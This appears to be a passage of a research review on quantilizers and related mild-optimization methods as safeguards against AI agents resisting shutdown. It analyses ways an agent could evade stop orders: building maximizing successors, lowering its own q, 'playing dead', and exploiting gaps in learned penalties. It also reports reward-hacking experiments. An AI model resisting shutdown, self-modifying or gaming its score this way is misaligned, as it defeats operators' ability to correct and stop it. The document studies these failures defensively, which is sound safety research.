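Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a more cautious one that asks a person for help when its candidate models disagree. The design, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), drops models with too little weight. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the person to choose instead.

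Suppose three models remain after an unfamiliar kind of stop order, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The table shows their predictions and the two ways of combining them.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Bayesian average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0% | 1% | 30% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Carry on | 3% | 9% | 10% | 5.5% | 3% |
| Comply | 97% | 90% | 60% | 91.2% | 60% |
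| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 37% |

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks blocking first, carrying on second, complying third and asking last. With the Bayesian average, it blocks 33% of the time, carries on 55% of the time and complies 12% of the time. It never blocks with the cautious imitator, because a single model that rules out blocking is enough to prevent it. Instead, it carries on 30% of the time and complies 70% of the time.

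If the imitator's set of plausible models includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. The same reasoning restores the quantilizer's bound, so the agent takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the person would. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

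The drawback is that someone has to answer the requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. In their toy example, an imitator starts with about half a million candidate models and learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. In 20 trials, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or in about 4% of the requests it handled, and no client left. With equal starting weights, the theorem's upper limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the evidence for a low rate of asking comes from the simulation.

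They also prove that events which are extremely unlikely under the person stay unlikely over a whole run of the imitator. This bound is very loose. Suppose there are two possible actions and 100 steps, the true model starts with half the weight, and the imitator considers any model that has at least a tenth of the combined weight of that model and all higher-ranked ones. The bound is then uninformative unless the person would cause the event less than once in about 10⁴⁶¹ times. It does not help with base rates like one in 10,000, so the limit on each action's probability is the useful part of the theory for shutdown.

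That limit depends on the true model of the person being among the candidates, which is unrealistic for any program that designers could run. Designers also have to decide how much weight a model needs without knowing how much weight the true model has. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

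*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise applies what it has learned in similar situations. The paper proves that the average gap between the mentor's reward and the agent's, and the rate at which the agent asks for help, both shrink towards zero over time, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

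This is a natural way to handle a first shutdown order, but the agent has to recognize the order as unfamiliar. Learning can also be very slow. If situations vary along a single dimension, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about 16 times as many steps, and with ten dimensions it takes about four million times as many. The guarantee is about reward, so it covers resistance only if the reward function penalizes resistance.

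### When obedience carries over to similar settings

Gunter and colleagues examine whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. Their first theorem covers agents whose policies are nearly optimal for a known reward. For example, if every policy within 0.2 points of the best one shuts down within 50 steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within 0.1 points of the best shuts down within 51. Two settings count as similar if their situations offer similar rewards and the same actions lead to similar situations.

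The theorem has an important exception, called playing dead. The new setting may contain a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but gives the agent a small chance of leaving and earning more reward. Nearly optimal agents may then go to this state and never really shut down, however small the difference between the two settings. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that no other state is too similar to shutdown. An imitator has the same difficulty if its records show people stopping work but not whether they quietly started again.

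Quantilizers with a moderate q are usually far from optimal, so the second theorem is more relevant to them. It covers a fixed policy, such as a language model's, whose probabilities change smoothly with its input. For small enough changes in the setting, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by at most a constant times the size of the change. With a single shutdown state, the constant is 110 if the agent typically takes about ten steps to shut down, and about 10,000 if it takes 100 steps. An agent that resists for a long time still counts as safe if it eventually shuts down.

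A quantilizer doesn't meet the smoothness condition, because a small change in the input can alter the ranking. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses to a stop order, suppose blocking ranks first and complying scores almost the same as carrying on. A tiny change in the input can then swap the order of those two, and at q = 0.1 the compliance rate jumps between 99% and 0%.

The theorem can still apply to the imitator, and the quantilizer's failure rate is then at most 1/q times the imitator's. Suppose tests show that the imitator fails to shut down in one run in 10,000, and a new setting can add at most 5 failures per 10,000 runs. A quantilizer that draws one policy for the whole run with q = 0.1 would then fail to shut down in at most 0.6% of runs. But if shutting down typically takes 100 steps, the theorem supports this figure only when the changes total no more than about 0.00000005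 across all states and actions. Gunter and colleagues warn that the permitted changes may be too small to be of practical use.

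## Whether a quantilizer stays a quantilizer

A quantilizer that never touches its own off switch can still write a program that disables the switch. The p/q limit protects the operators only until the agent delegates its work to another system, unless the agent is reflectively stable, meaning that it keeps the same way of choosing actions in itself and its successors.

*Embedded Agency* treats an agent changing itself and building a successor as the same problem, because the agent's future self is another part of the world that its actions shape. A successor can therefore be a rewritten copy of the agent, a newly trained model or a script left running overnight.

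### Satisficers that build maximizers

The worry predates quantilizers and appears in Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong considers a self-improving satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. A maximizer with the same utility function would do at least as well, so a satisficer with a plan that meets its target can also meet it by becoming a maximizer. When the original plan is complicated and the self-modification is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier. Armstrong concludes that, without extremely well-written rules against this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

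One of the post's commenters gives an example in which a satisficer's only acceptable choice is to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the nine, so she expects only 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the nine and take the ten, so she expects exactly nine.

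Other commenters object that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, but becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, so it has no reason to avoid that either. *Mild optimization*, a reference page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximizer.

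Yudkowsky wants an agent that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints the car and stops. Such an agent must not count replacing itself with a maximizer as a mild solution, even if the replacement takes little effort. It also must not count building a second AI that optimizes hard as mild, although building a second mild AI might be acceptable. Yudkowsky also wants the setting for how mild the agent is to be stable, which for a quantilizer means that q should keep the value the designers chose.

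### What the cap does for delegation

A quantilizer in Sally's place would also rank the rewrite first, but its probability of choosing it would be at most 1/q times the rewrite's probability under the base distribution. This is why MIRI thinks quantilizers can avoid the satisficer's flaw. *Mild optimization* also describes quantilizers as a step towards stability, because a quantilizer isn't as willing to turn itself into a maximizer as to stay a quantilizer.

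*Embedded Agency* says that quantilization probably doesn't "tile", meaning that a quantilizer wouldn't reliably produce further quantilizers. A quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its procedure when it improves itself or builds new agents.

These two views are compatible. In the earlier heating example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 scored an average of 7.2 and a maximizer scored 9. A quantilizer that scores possible successors this way will therefore rank the maximizer above a copy of itself. It avoids choosing the maximizer only because people rarely build maximizers, so the stability of its design depends on human habits.

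Even if the agent rarely delegates, delegation could cause more blocked shutdowns than the agent's own behaviour. Suppose people block a stop order once in 10,000 times and build a maximizer once in 1,000 tasks, and that the maximizer blocks every stop order. With q = 0.1, the agent blocks an order itself at most 0.1% of the time, but it may build a maximizer in up to 1% of tasks.

The risk also accumulates over generations. If each quantilizer has a 1% chance of building a maximizer as its successor and otherwise builds another quantilizer, the chance of a maximizer appearing within 50 generations is about 39%. A maximizer has no comparable tendency to turn back into a quantilizer, since that would usually lower its score.

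### When building optimizers is ordinary work

Software engineers delegate to optimizers as part of their ordinary work when they call optimization routines, train models and launch AI agents. The case for quantilizers, however, assumes that such delegation is bizarre for a person.

If engineers delegate a task to an optimizer 5% of the time, then p = 0.05, and with q = 0.05 the bound is 0.05/0.05 = 100%. If delegating ranks first, it fills the entire top 5% that the quantilizer samples from, so the quantilizer always delegates. With the same q, a quantilizer that imitates clerks who delegate once in 10,000 times would delegate at most 0.2% of the time.

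Most of this delegation may be harmless, though. A program that finds short delivery routes is an optimizer, but it won't resist shutdown. The table divides the engineers' 5% into three kinds and assumes the score ranks the four options from top to bottom.

| What the engineer does | Base probability | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches an agent that ignores stop orders | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
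| Launches an agent that obeys them | 0.95% | 1.9% | 19% | 90% |
| Runs a narrow optimizer | 4% | 8% | 80% | 0% |
| Does the work directly | 95% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 0.05, the agent always delegates, but it launches something that ignores stop orders only 1% of the time. The relevant base rate is therefore that of building successors that resist shutdown, which can be much lower than the rate of building optimizers of any kind.

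The base rate could also be much higher than the table assumes. Someone who is told to stop work will usually stop, but may not find and stop every scheduled job and background process they have started. Passing on a stop order takes extra effort, as in Soares and colleagues' example of machines on a building site. If half of the agents that engineers launch would keep running after the engineer was told to stop, the base rate would be 0.5%, and the bound at q = 0.05 would be 10%.

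The limit on expected harm still applies when delegation is common. If everything people do, including the later effects of the programs they build, causes little harm on average, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that average. But designers would have to estimate the average from records of past programs, which may have been much less capable than the ones the agent could build, and those records won't include harms that no program has yet been able to cause.

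Direct self-modification poses another difficulty because people can't rewrite their own decision procedures. The act has no base rate if the base distribution describes people literally, but if it describes what an engineer would do when maintaining a system like the agent, editing the system's settings may be routine.

### Small changes that add up

A quantilizer can lose the protection of quantilizing by repeatedly lowering its own q, without ever building a maximizer. Suppose that in each monthly round of maintenance, 2% of engineers would lower q from 0.1 to 0.01 to get better results. If this change ranks above every other option, an agent maintaining itself with q = 0.1 has a 20% chance of making it each month, and about a 93% chance of making it within a year. At q = 0.01, the agent picks only from the top 1% of options. If 2% of engineers would lower q again, and this again ranks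 first, the agent is certain to do so the next month.

Raising q would normally reduce the score, so that option falls below the cut and q drifts only downward. A rule against building maximizers wouldn't catch this drift, because each change adjusts only one number. Human designers are also tempted to lower q, and *Embedded Agency* warns that the eventual failure may be sudden.

Changing the base distribution can do the same damage while q stays fixed. An agent that switches from imitating people who block one order in 10,000 to people who block one in 1,000 loses as much protection against blocking as if it had cut q to a tenth.

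Retraining a quantilizer on its own outputs is a particularly easy way to lower its effective q. An agent with q = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of human behaviour, as ranked by its score. If its designers train a new imitator on those samples and quantilize again with the same score and the same q, the new agent samples from the top tenth of that top tenth. This is exactly equivalent to one round at q = 0.01, although q is still set to 0.1.

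The table shows how often blocking occurs in each round, assuming that people block one in 10,000 orders, blocking ranks first, and the imitator learns its training data perfectly. The first round uses only human records. Later rounds mix these with outputs from the previous round.

| Round | Only the agent's outputs | Half the agent's outputs | 5% the agent's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
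| 2 | 1% | 0.55% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.17% |
| 4 | 100% | 14% | 0.18% |

Adding human records slows the growth but stops it only if the agent's outputs make up a smaller share of the data than q. If that share is s, the rate of blocking settles at p(1 − s)/(q − s). With s = 5%, the rate is 0.19%, which is 19 times the human rate instead of ten times. Designers could easily let s exceed q without noticing if they collect new training data from an office where the agent already does much of the work.

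#### Repeating the process on purpose

Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes quantilizing repeatedly over whole question-answering systems. People supply the first base distribution and scoring rule, and the systems chosen in each round supply both for the next. Demski hopes the systems will learn to interpret human feedback better than any fixed rule could.

Each round can multiply the risk of a catastrophic system by 1/q, so after enough rounds nothing limits that risk. Demski thinks this might be avoidable if the systems also get better at recognizing catastrophes with each round. For example, if the first round carries a 1% risk and each later round carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2%. But Demski doesn't know how to show that the systems would improve fast enough.

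Random choice may cause drift in this setting. If one round picks a poor scoring rule, that rule will give high scores to poor systems, which will then supply more poor rules, and nothing in the process corrects the error. Very few random systems may fit the training data well enough to preserve the intended values, while many others have different values that are just as coherent. The probability of catastrophe under the base distribution could then be higher than q, which would make the bound useless from the first round.

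Demski suggests sampling only systems close to the current one, and continuing only if each new system is better than all earlier ones. The process would stop when it could no longer rule out its predecessors safely. This approach requires a good measure of closeness, because a system that differs in a single answer might recommend a scoring rule that later reverses its own values. It also requires reliable estimates of risk from every system in the chain, since one bad estimate could allow a catastrophe.

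### Trying to keep the design in place

#### Removing delegation from the base distribution

Designers could filter out acts of delegation and self-modification before the agent samples. Even an imperfect filter helps a quantilizer. If engineers delegate 5% of the time and the filter catches 99% of those acts, the remaining base rate is about 0.05%, and an agent with q = 0.05 delegates at most about 1% of the time.

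The filter still has to recognize most of the relevant acts. Armstrong concedes in the comments that a rule against unleashing a maximizer "or something similar" is very tricky to code. *Mild optimization* explains why there is no obvious boundary between these acts and others. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state, and at many steps in its reasoning an agent could just as easily take the best option as a random good one. A strict filter would block many of the acts that make an engineer useful, while a loose one would allow the gradual changes to q described above.

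Some optimizers also arise without anyone choosing to build them. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search through a large enough space of possible solutions may turn up an agent with its own goal. A filter on deliberate delegation would miss this, because the agent came only from a search.

#### Giving it a low score

Suppose an agent's base distribution delegates 5% of the time. If the score ranks all delegation last, the agent never delegates for any q up to 0.95. Nayebi's design includes a penalty of this kind. One part of its score measures how much an action changes certain protected quantities, which can include whether the assistant's five scores and their weights stay the same.

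This wouldn't automatically keep a quantilizer a quantilizer. An agent could leave all five scores and weights alone and still lower q or replace its base distribution, so designers would have to add both to the list. The penalty is also an average over the list, so with ten protected quantities, completely changing only one incurs a tenth of the maximum penalty. If task performance runs from −1 to 1 and has a weight of 1, the penalty then needs a weight above 20 to outweigh the largest gain on the task.

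As with shutdown resistance, low scores don't reduce the chance of choosing methods that the scoring fails to detect. Only the cap of p/q limits that chance.

#### Deriving q from what the agent believes

An agent might keep its design if it agreed with the reasons for that design. According to *Mild optimization*, an expected-utility maximizer would quantilize if it believed that an adversary could make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, within a limit on the average harm under the base distribution. Such an agent would judge possible successors by the result they can guarantee, not by their average score.

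In the heating example, suppose the agent believes that hidden costs average at most 0.1 under the base distribution. The adversary could assign all of this cost to tampering with the meter, which has a base probability of 1%, so tampering could have a hidden cost of 10. The best q is then 0.15, as in the earlier case of a known cost of 10. The agent would therefore have a reason to keep q at 0.15 if it started there, and to move to 0.15 if it started at 0.1. The reason to stay at 0.15 is the motive that *Embedded Agency* found missing, and it favours calculating q over setting it by hand.

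The agent has this reason to remain a quantilizer only while it believes that hidden costs could be large. If it became convinced that they averaged less than 0.02, always tampering would have the best guarantee, and the agent would choose to become a maximizer. A long run without visible problems might well convince it. The agent also has to assume that its successors' actions could have the same hidden costs as its own. Otherwise, it could get a successor to do the tampering and leave those costs out of its worst-case calculation.

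#### Requiring successors to accept shutdown

Designers could drop the demand that successors be quantilizers and require only that they obey stop orders, as Soares and colleagues did in their fourth demand. A maximizing successor would then be acceptable if it reliably stopped when told. Nayebi extends the five-part score to agents that create other agents, and proves a limit on the probability that they violate any of the safety conditions. As with the single-decision limit described earlier, little about quantilizers follows from this result.

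Checking a successor is also hard in general. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an adversary has modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible, because such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever finish). A successor with arbitrary code presents the same difficulty. Nayebi also shows that an efficient randomized check is possible over a fixed, limited number of steps, so designers could allow only successors that switch themselves off after a short time unless someone renews their permission.

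A quantilizer would still have to rely on successors that may be smarter than it is. *Embedded Agency* compares this to planning a drive through a new city, where you choose the route in advance but trust your future self to handle each turn. Existing mathematical results on this kind of trust cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold.

### Agents that aim for a target range

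Researchers on SatisfIA, a project on AI agents that don't maximize, instead give the agent an *aspiration*, such as an acceptable range for the expected total of some quantity. The agent has no reason to go beyond that range. The researchers don't recommend quantilizers, because quantilizing over whole policies soon takes too much computation in complex environments, and harmful plans may not be rare enough for a random draw to avoid them. They prefer to use explicit safety criteria to choose among the plans that meet the aspiration.

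*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for this. With a single quantity, it works roughly as follows. Suppose the agent wants an expected total between 4 and 6. It first picks an action on safety grounds, which can lead to totals between 7 and 10, and shifts its target for that action to the nearest range that fits, 7 to 9. It then picks a counteracting action that can lead to totals between 0 and 3, with a target of 1 to 3. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability brings the expected total back to between 4 and 6. After acting, the agent carries the new target forward and repeats the process.

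An agent that starts as a satisficer can become milder under this algorithm. If it initially accepts any total from 4 up to the highest possible, its target range may shrink as it acts until the top falls below the maximum still available. Maximizing the total would then miss the target. The kind of satisficer Armstrong describes has no such upper limit, so a maximizer always satisfies it.

An upper limit discourages the agent from handing the task to a maximizer of the same quantity. But even if the target range is modest, the agent could use a successor that maximizes the chance of landing in it, and that successor would have a reason to prevent a shutdown that would leave the total at zero.

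SatisfIA requires designers to hard-code the agent's decision algorithm, so that training can't replace it with a maximizer. The agent could still cause another agent to maximize. The project acknowledges that preventing this would need a further rule along the lines of "do not cause maximization by other agents", which it leaves out of scope. One safety criterion that Dima and colleagues suggest is closeness to a default policy learned from people, which would discourage outsourcing maximization if people rarely do so. But they measure closeness by KL divergence, which doesn't cap how much more likely any single act can become than under the default policy.

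## Experiments with quantilizers and similar methods

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a quantilizer resists shutdown. Hudson tested agents on small shutdown tasks, as did Cullen and colleagues, but none of these agents was a quantilizer.

The closest existing experiments give a quantilizer, or a similar method, a faulty score and measure how well it does on the true goal. They can show whether a trained agent gets the protection that the theorems guarantee, but not how often it would disable a shutdown switch, because none of them includes one.

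### Carey's three games

Carey altered three standard computer games so that the agent's score differed from the true goal.

| Game | Score | True goal | Human runs | What a maximizer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right at each step | Reach the finish line quickly | 901 | To stay on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Keep moving forward without falling | 3,835 | To lean forward and fall over |
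| Video Pinball | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | To trap the ball between two bumpers |

Carey trained each quantilizer, a neural network, to predict the player's next action in the highest-scoring fraction q of human runs. An imitator learned from all the runs. The maximizers learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to raise the score.

The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true goal in all three games, but they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. Larger values of q brought little improvement there. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, which ignores the score.

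Small quantiles left the networks with little training data. One percent of the runs is about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and a network trained on four games of pinball may play badly for reasons unrelated to quantilizing. An exact quantilizer's average score can't fall as q gets smaller, but the pinball scores showed no clear trend, so the trained networks were poor copies of the best human play. This is disappointing because, of the three games, Carey's guarantee for quantilizers applies only to Video Pinball.

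#### Two errors that the theorem ignores

The theorem assumes that an agent samples exactly from the top fraction of a known base distribution. Carey points out that a trained agent has only a sample of human runs and that its network only approximates the behaviour in the runs it keeps.

Suppose people block shutdown in one run in 10,000. A set of 3,835 runs has about a 32% chance of including at least one of these. If it includes none, a quantilizer that copied its data perfectly would never block shutdown. If it includes one, and blocking ranks first, that run is one of the 38 kept at q = 0.01, so the agent blocks shutdown about 2.6% of the time. The p/q limit of 1% holds on average over all the data sets the designers might have collected, but it can fail for the one they have.

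The second error is easy to see in Hopper. The human players could push each of the robot's three joints forwards, backwards or not at all, but the trained agents applied the average of the predicted pushes. An agent that predicted a 60% chance of a forward push and a 40% chance of none would push at 60% strength, which no player could do. A quantilizer can be at most 1/q times as likely as the human players to take any action, so it would never take one that they had no chance of taking. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the agent behind Carey's best result.

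#### The game most like a shutdown task

In Mountain Car, a run ends when the car crosses the finish line. An agent that earns points for every step spent on the right-hand hill does best by never finishing, and the maximizer learned to do this. On average, the quantilizers finished sooner than the maximizer but somewhat later than the imitator. Carey doesn't establish whether they were slower than the imitator because the score favoured slow runs or because the networks learned badly.

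This is weak evidence about shutdown. The goal of the game was to finish, so the human players had reason to end the run, whereas a person who is told to stop may want to keep working.

### A teacher that learned to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument behind their main theorem, that an agent can use a small allowance of KL divergence to switch to simple behaviour that people would never show. They used the base version of Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text.

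Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's. A separate model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received each rating as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers first tried the usual method of subtracting a fixed penalty for divergence. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning. They therefore set a hard limit on total divergence over the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

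With an allowance of 29 bits, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence gave the agent a steady reward. The agent used much of its allowance in its first few turns to establish this pattern. Staying silent then used very little more, because Mixtral itself predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 14 bits, it couldn't ensure empty replies, but it used nearly its whole allowance to get them and had moderate success.

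Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the agent with the larger allowance.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 14 bits against original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 29 bits against original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 29 bits against 14 bits | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the allowance did not make the agent behave more like the original model. The agent was silent about as often as before with an allowance of 14 bits, and more often with 29. The evidence comes from only three training runs at the larger allowance and four at the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

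These allowances are far larger than those of a moderate quantilizer. An allowance of 14 bits corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, and one of 29 bits to a q of about 1 in 485 million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would make a silent conversation at most ten times as likely as it is under Mixtral.

The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that Mixtral imitates people accurately. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, silence is more likely from Mixtral than from real teachers, which weakens a quantilizer's protection at any q. However, they didn't measure how often real teachers stay silent.

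Disabling a shutdown switch has a similar structure to staying silent, although staying silent is not a way of resisting shutdown. Disabling the switch takes one unusual act, after which an agent can go on working normally, so a limit on total divergence may do little to prevent it.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the practical method most similar to quantilizing. It draws n responses from a base model and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training of the model.

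Best-of-n can choose an act only if it is among the n draws. If the base model takes the act with probability p, the chance of drawing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. Best-of-n therefore takes any act at most n times as often as the base model, however wrong the score is. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same upper bound.

The two methods can still behave very differently. The table uses the earlier example of a stop order. Out of every 1,000 responses, one blocks the order, 99 carry on despite it, and 900 comply. The score ranks blocking highest, then carrying on, then complying.

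| n | Best-of-n blocks | Best-of-n complies | Quantilizer with q = 1/n blocks | Quantilizer complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 81% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 35% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | Almost never | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost never | 100% | 0% |

At n = 10, both methods block about 1% of the time, but best-of-n complies with about a third of orders because sometimes all ten draws comply. In exchange, best-of-n scores somewhat lower. With no ties, its choice outranks 91% of the base distribution on average, compared with 95% for the quantilizer. That could be a good trade for an operator who cares about ordinary obedience as well as sabotage.

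Best-of-n also stays closer to the base model in KL divergence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound on this divergence that comes to about 2 bits at n = 10, compared with 3.3 bits for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

As with quantilizing, the cap applies to each draw. If an agent uses best-of-10 for every action, a five-step plan can again become up to 100,000 times more likely.

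#### Choosing n when the score is wrong

Experiments with language models show that a larger n in best-of-n sampling can make the results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used models with 1.4 billion parameters. In one test, the score disagreed with the true reward only on the top 5% of 60,000 responses. At n = 50, at least one draw falls in that top 5% about 92% of the time, and best-of-n then chooses from it. From about n = 50, a tuned method that doesn't always take the top response earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

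In another test, the researchers generated 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They treated an established reward model's scores as the true reward and trained other scoring models on its preferences. Where optimizing the faulty score did harm, they could find the value of n at which best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, gave the highest true reward. A softer version, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, reached the same peak without the later decline. If a score was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was equivalent to ignoring it and sampling from the base model.

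Tuning n this way would not protect a shutdown switch. The best n depends on average true reward, and blocking the switch barely affects that average if its base rate is one in 10,000. Even at n = 50, it would happen at most 0.5% of the time. As with q, designers would have to choose n from the base rate and how much blocking they can tolerate.

Correcting the score is an alternative to reducing n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that lowers the scores of responses whose quality is uncertain. The researchers train the correction only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also apply it to harder mathematics and a broad set of reasoning tasks. Such a correction might lower the ranking of blocking because blocking is unusual, but it could also penalize good new ideas. If it failed to recognize blocking, the cap of np would still apply.

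That cap is relative to the base model with its current instructions, so it offers no protection if someone changes the instructions to raise the score. Wahi reports that one revised prompt raised the pass rate on one measure from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the evaluator's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. A new prompt gives the system a new base distribution, so the designers would have to measure the base rate of blocking again.

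### Penalties for leaving a base policy

Limits on single responses don't protect against harm that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared two ways of keeping an agent close to a base policy during a long task. One penalizes differences in the actions it chooses in each situation, and the other penalizes differences in *occupancy*, the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action. Kosoy's quantilal control also limits shares of time, but it uses the largest ratio between the agent's share and the base policy's, while the occupancy penalty uses an average.

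Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties with five faulty scores. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each result for a trained agent is the median of five training runs, and results with a penalty use the penalty weight that worked best.

| Task | Fault in the score | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
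| Pandemic control | Omits political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Puts cost before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards making plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | Comes from a weaker reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty |

Without a penalty, the agents did worse than the base policy on every task. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps so that the cars already on it could go faster. Agents trained with the occupancy penalty did better than the base policy on all four tasks where the two penalties differed. The action penalty did not improve pandemic control or insulin doses.

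In the insulin task, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in every choice, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The same problem arises when an agent gets around a stop order through a series of ordinary steps. It doesn't arise in the language-model task, where each response is a separate decision and the two penalties are equivalent.

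#### Why an average is weaker than a cap

The occupancy penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the agent's share of time to the base policy's, averaged over what the agent does, minus 1. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the ratio never exceeds 10, so the divergence is at most 9.

As with a KL limit, an agent with the same limit on this average could still concentrate on one rare act. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 blocks, an agent limited to a chi-squared divergence of 9 could block about 9.6% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer and about 43% under the KL limit. A chi-squared limit therefore protects a switch much better than a KL limit, but not as well as a cap on every act. Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared as a penalty rather than a limit, so a large enough gain in score could outweigh it.

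#### A learned penalty can miss rare acts

Designers usually can't calculate occupancy exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's and estimate the occupancy ratios. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained this way still did some things the base policy never did. In theory, the penalty for such behaviour is unlimited, but the second network had too little training to detect it reliably. Longer training greatly reduced the time agents spent on it.

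Liu and colleagues also trained agents to do well under the worst true reward that still has a given correlation with the score under the base policy. These agents had better worst-case results and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. The worst-case results exclude runs in which an agent did something the base policy never does, because the possible loss in them has no limit. Those runs could be the most important for shutdown.

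Liu and colleagues prove that the average error in the estimated ratios, excluding error due to the network's limits, falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving this part of the error takes about 16 times as much data. The average also gives little weight to acts that are rare under the base policy. Suppose the base policy blocks shutdown 0.01% of the time and the agent blocks it 10% of the time, a ratio of 1,000. Estimating that ratio as zero would add only 0.1 to the average error. Good average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an agent would be penalized for disabling its switch.

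All of these methods need a base policy worth staying close to. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) address cases where no such policy exists. They ask people to compare the agent's runs with those of a mediocre policy, then use the comparisons to correct the reward function. This could lower the reward for blocking shutdown, but only if blocking appears in the runs that people compare.

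### How to test a quantilizer on shutdown

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) already includes a suitable environment, a simulated warehouse similar to Hudson's board. Operators often need to stop the agent in a narrow corridor so that it doesn't collide with workers, but the agent gets the highest reward if it first presses a button that prevents them from stopping it.

An experimenter could record people playing this game, quantilize over their complete runs, and compare how often people and the quantilizer press the button. If people press it once in 1,000 runs and q = 0.1, the quantilizer should press it in at most 1% of runs. About 300 quantilizer runs without a press would support that limit with 95% confidence. It would take about 3,000 human runs without a press to confirm that the human rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

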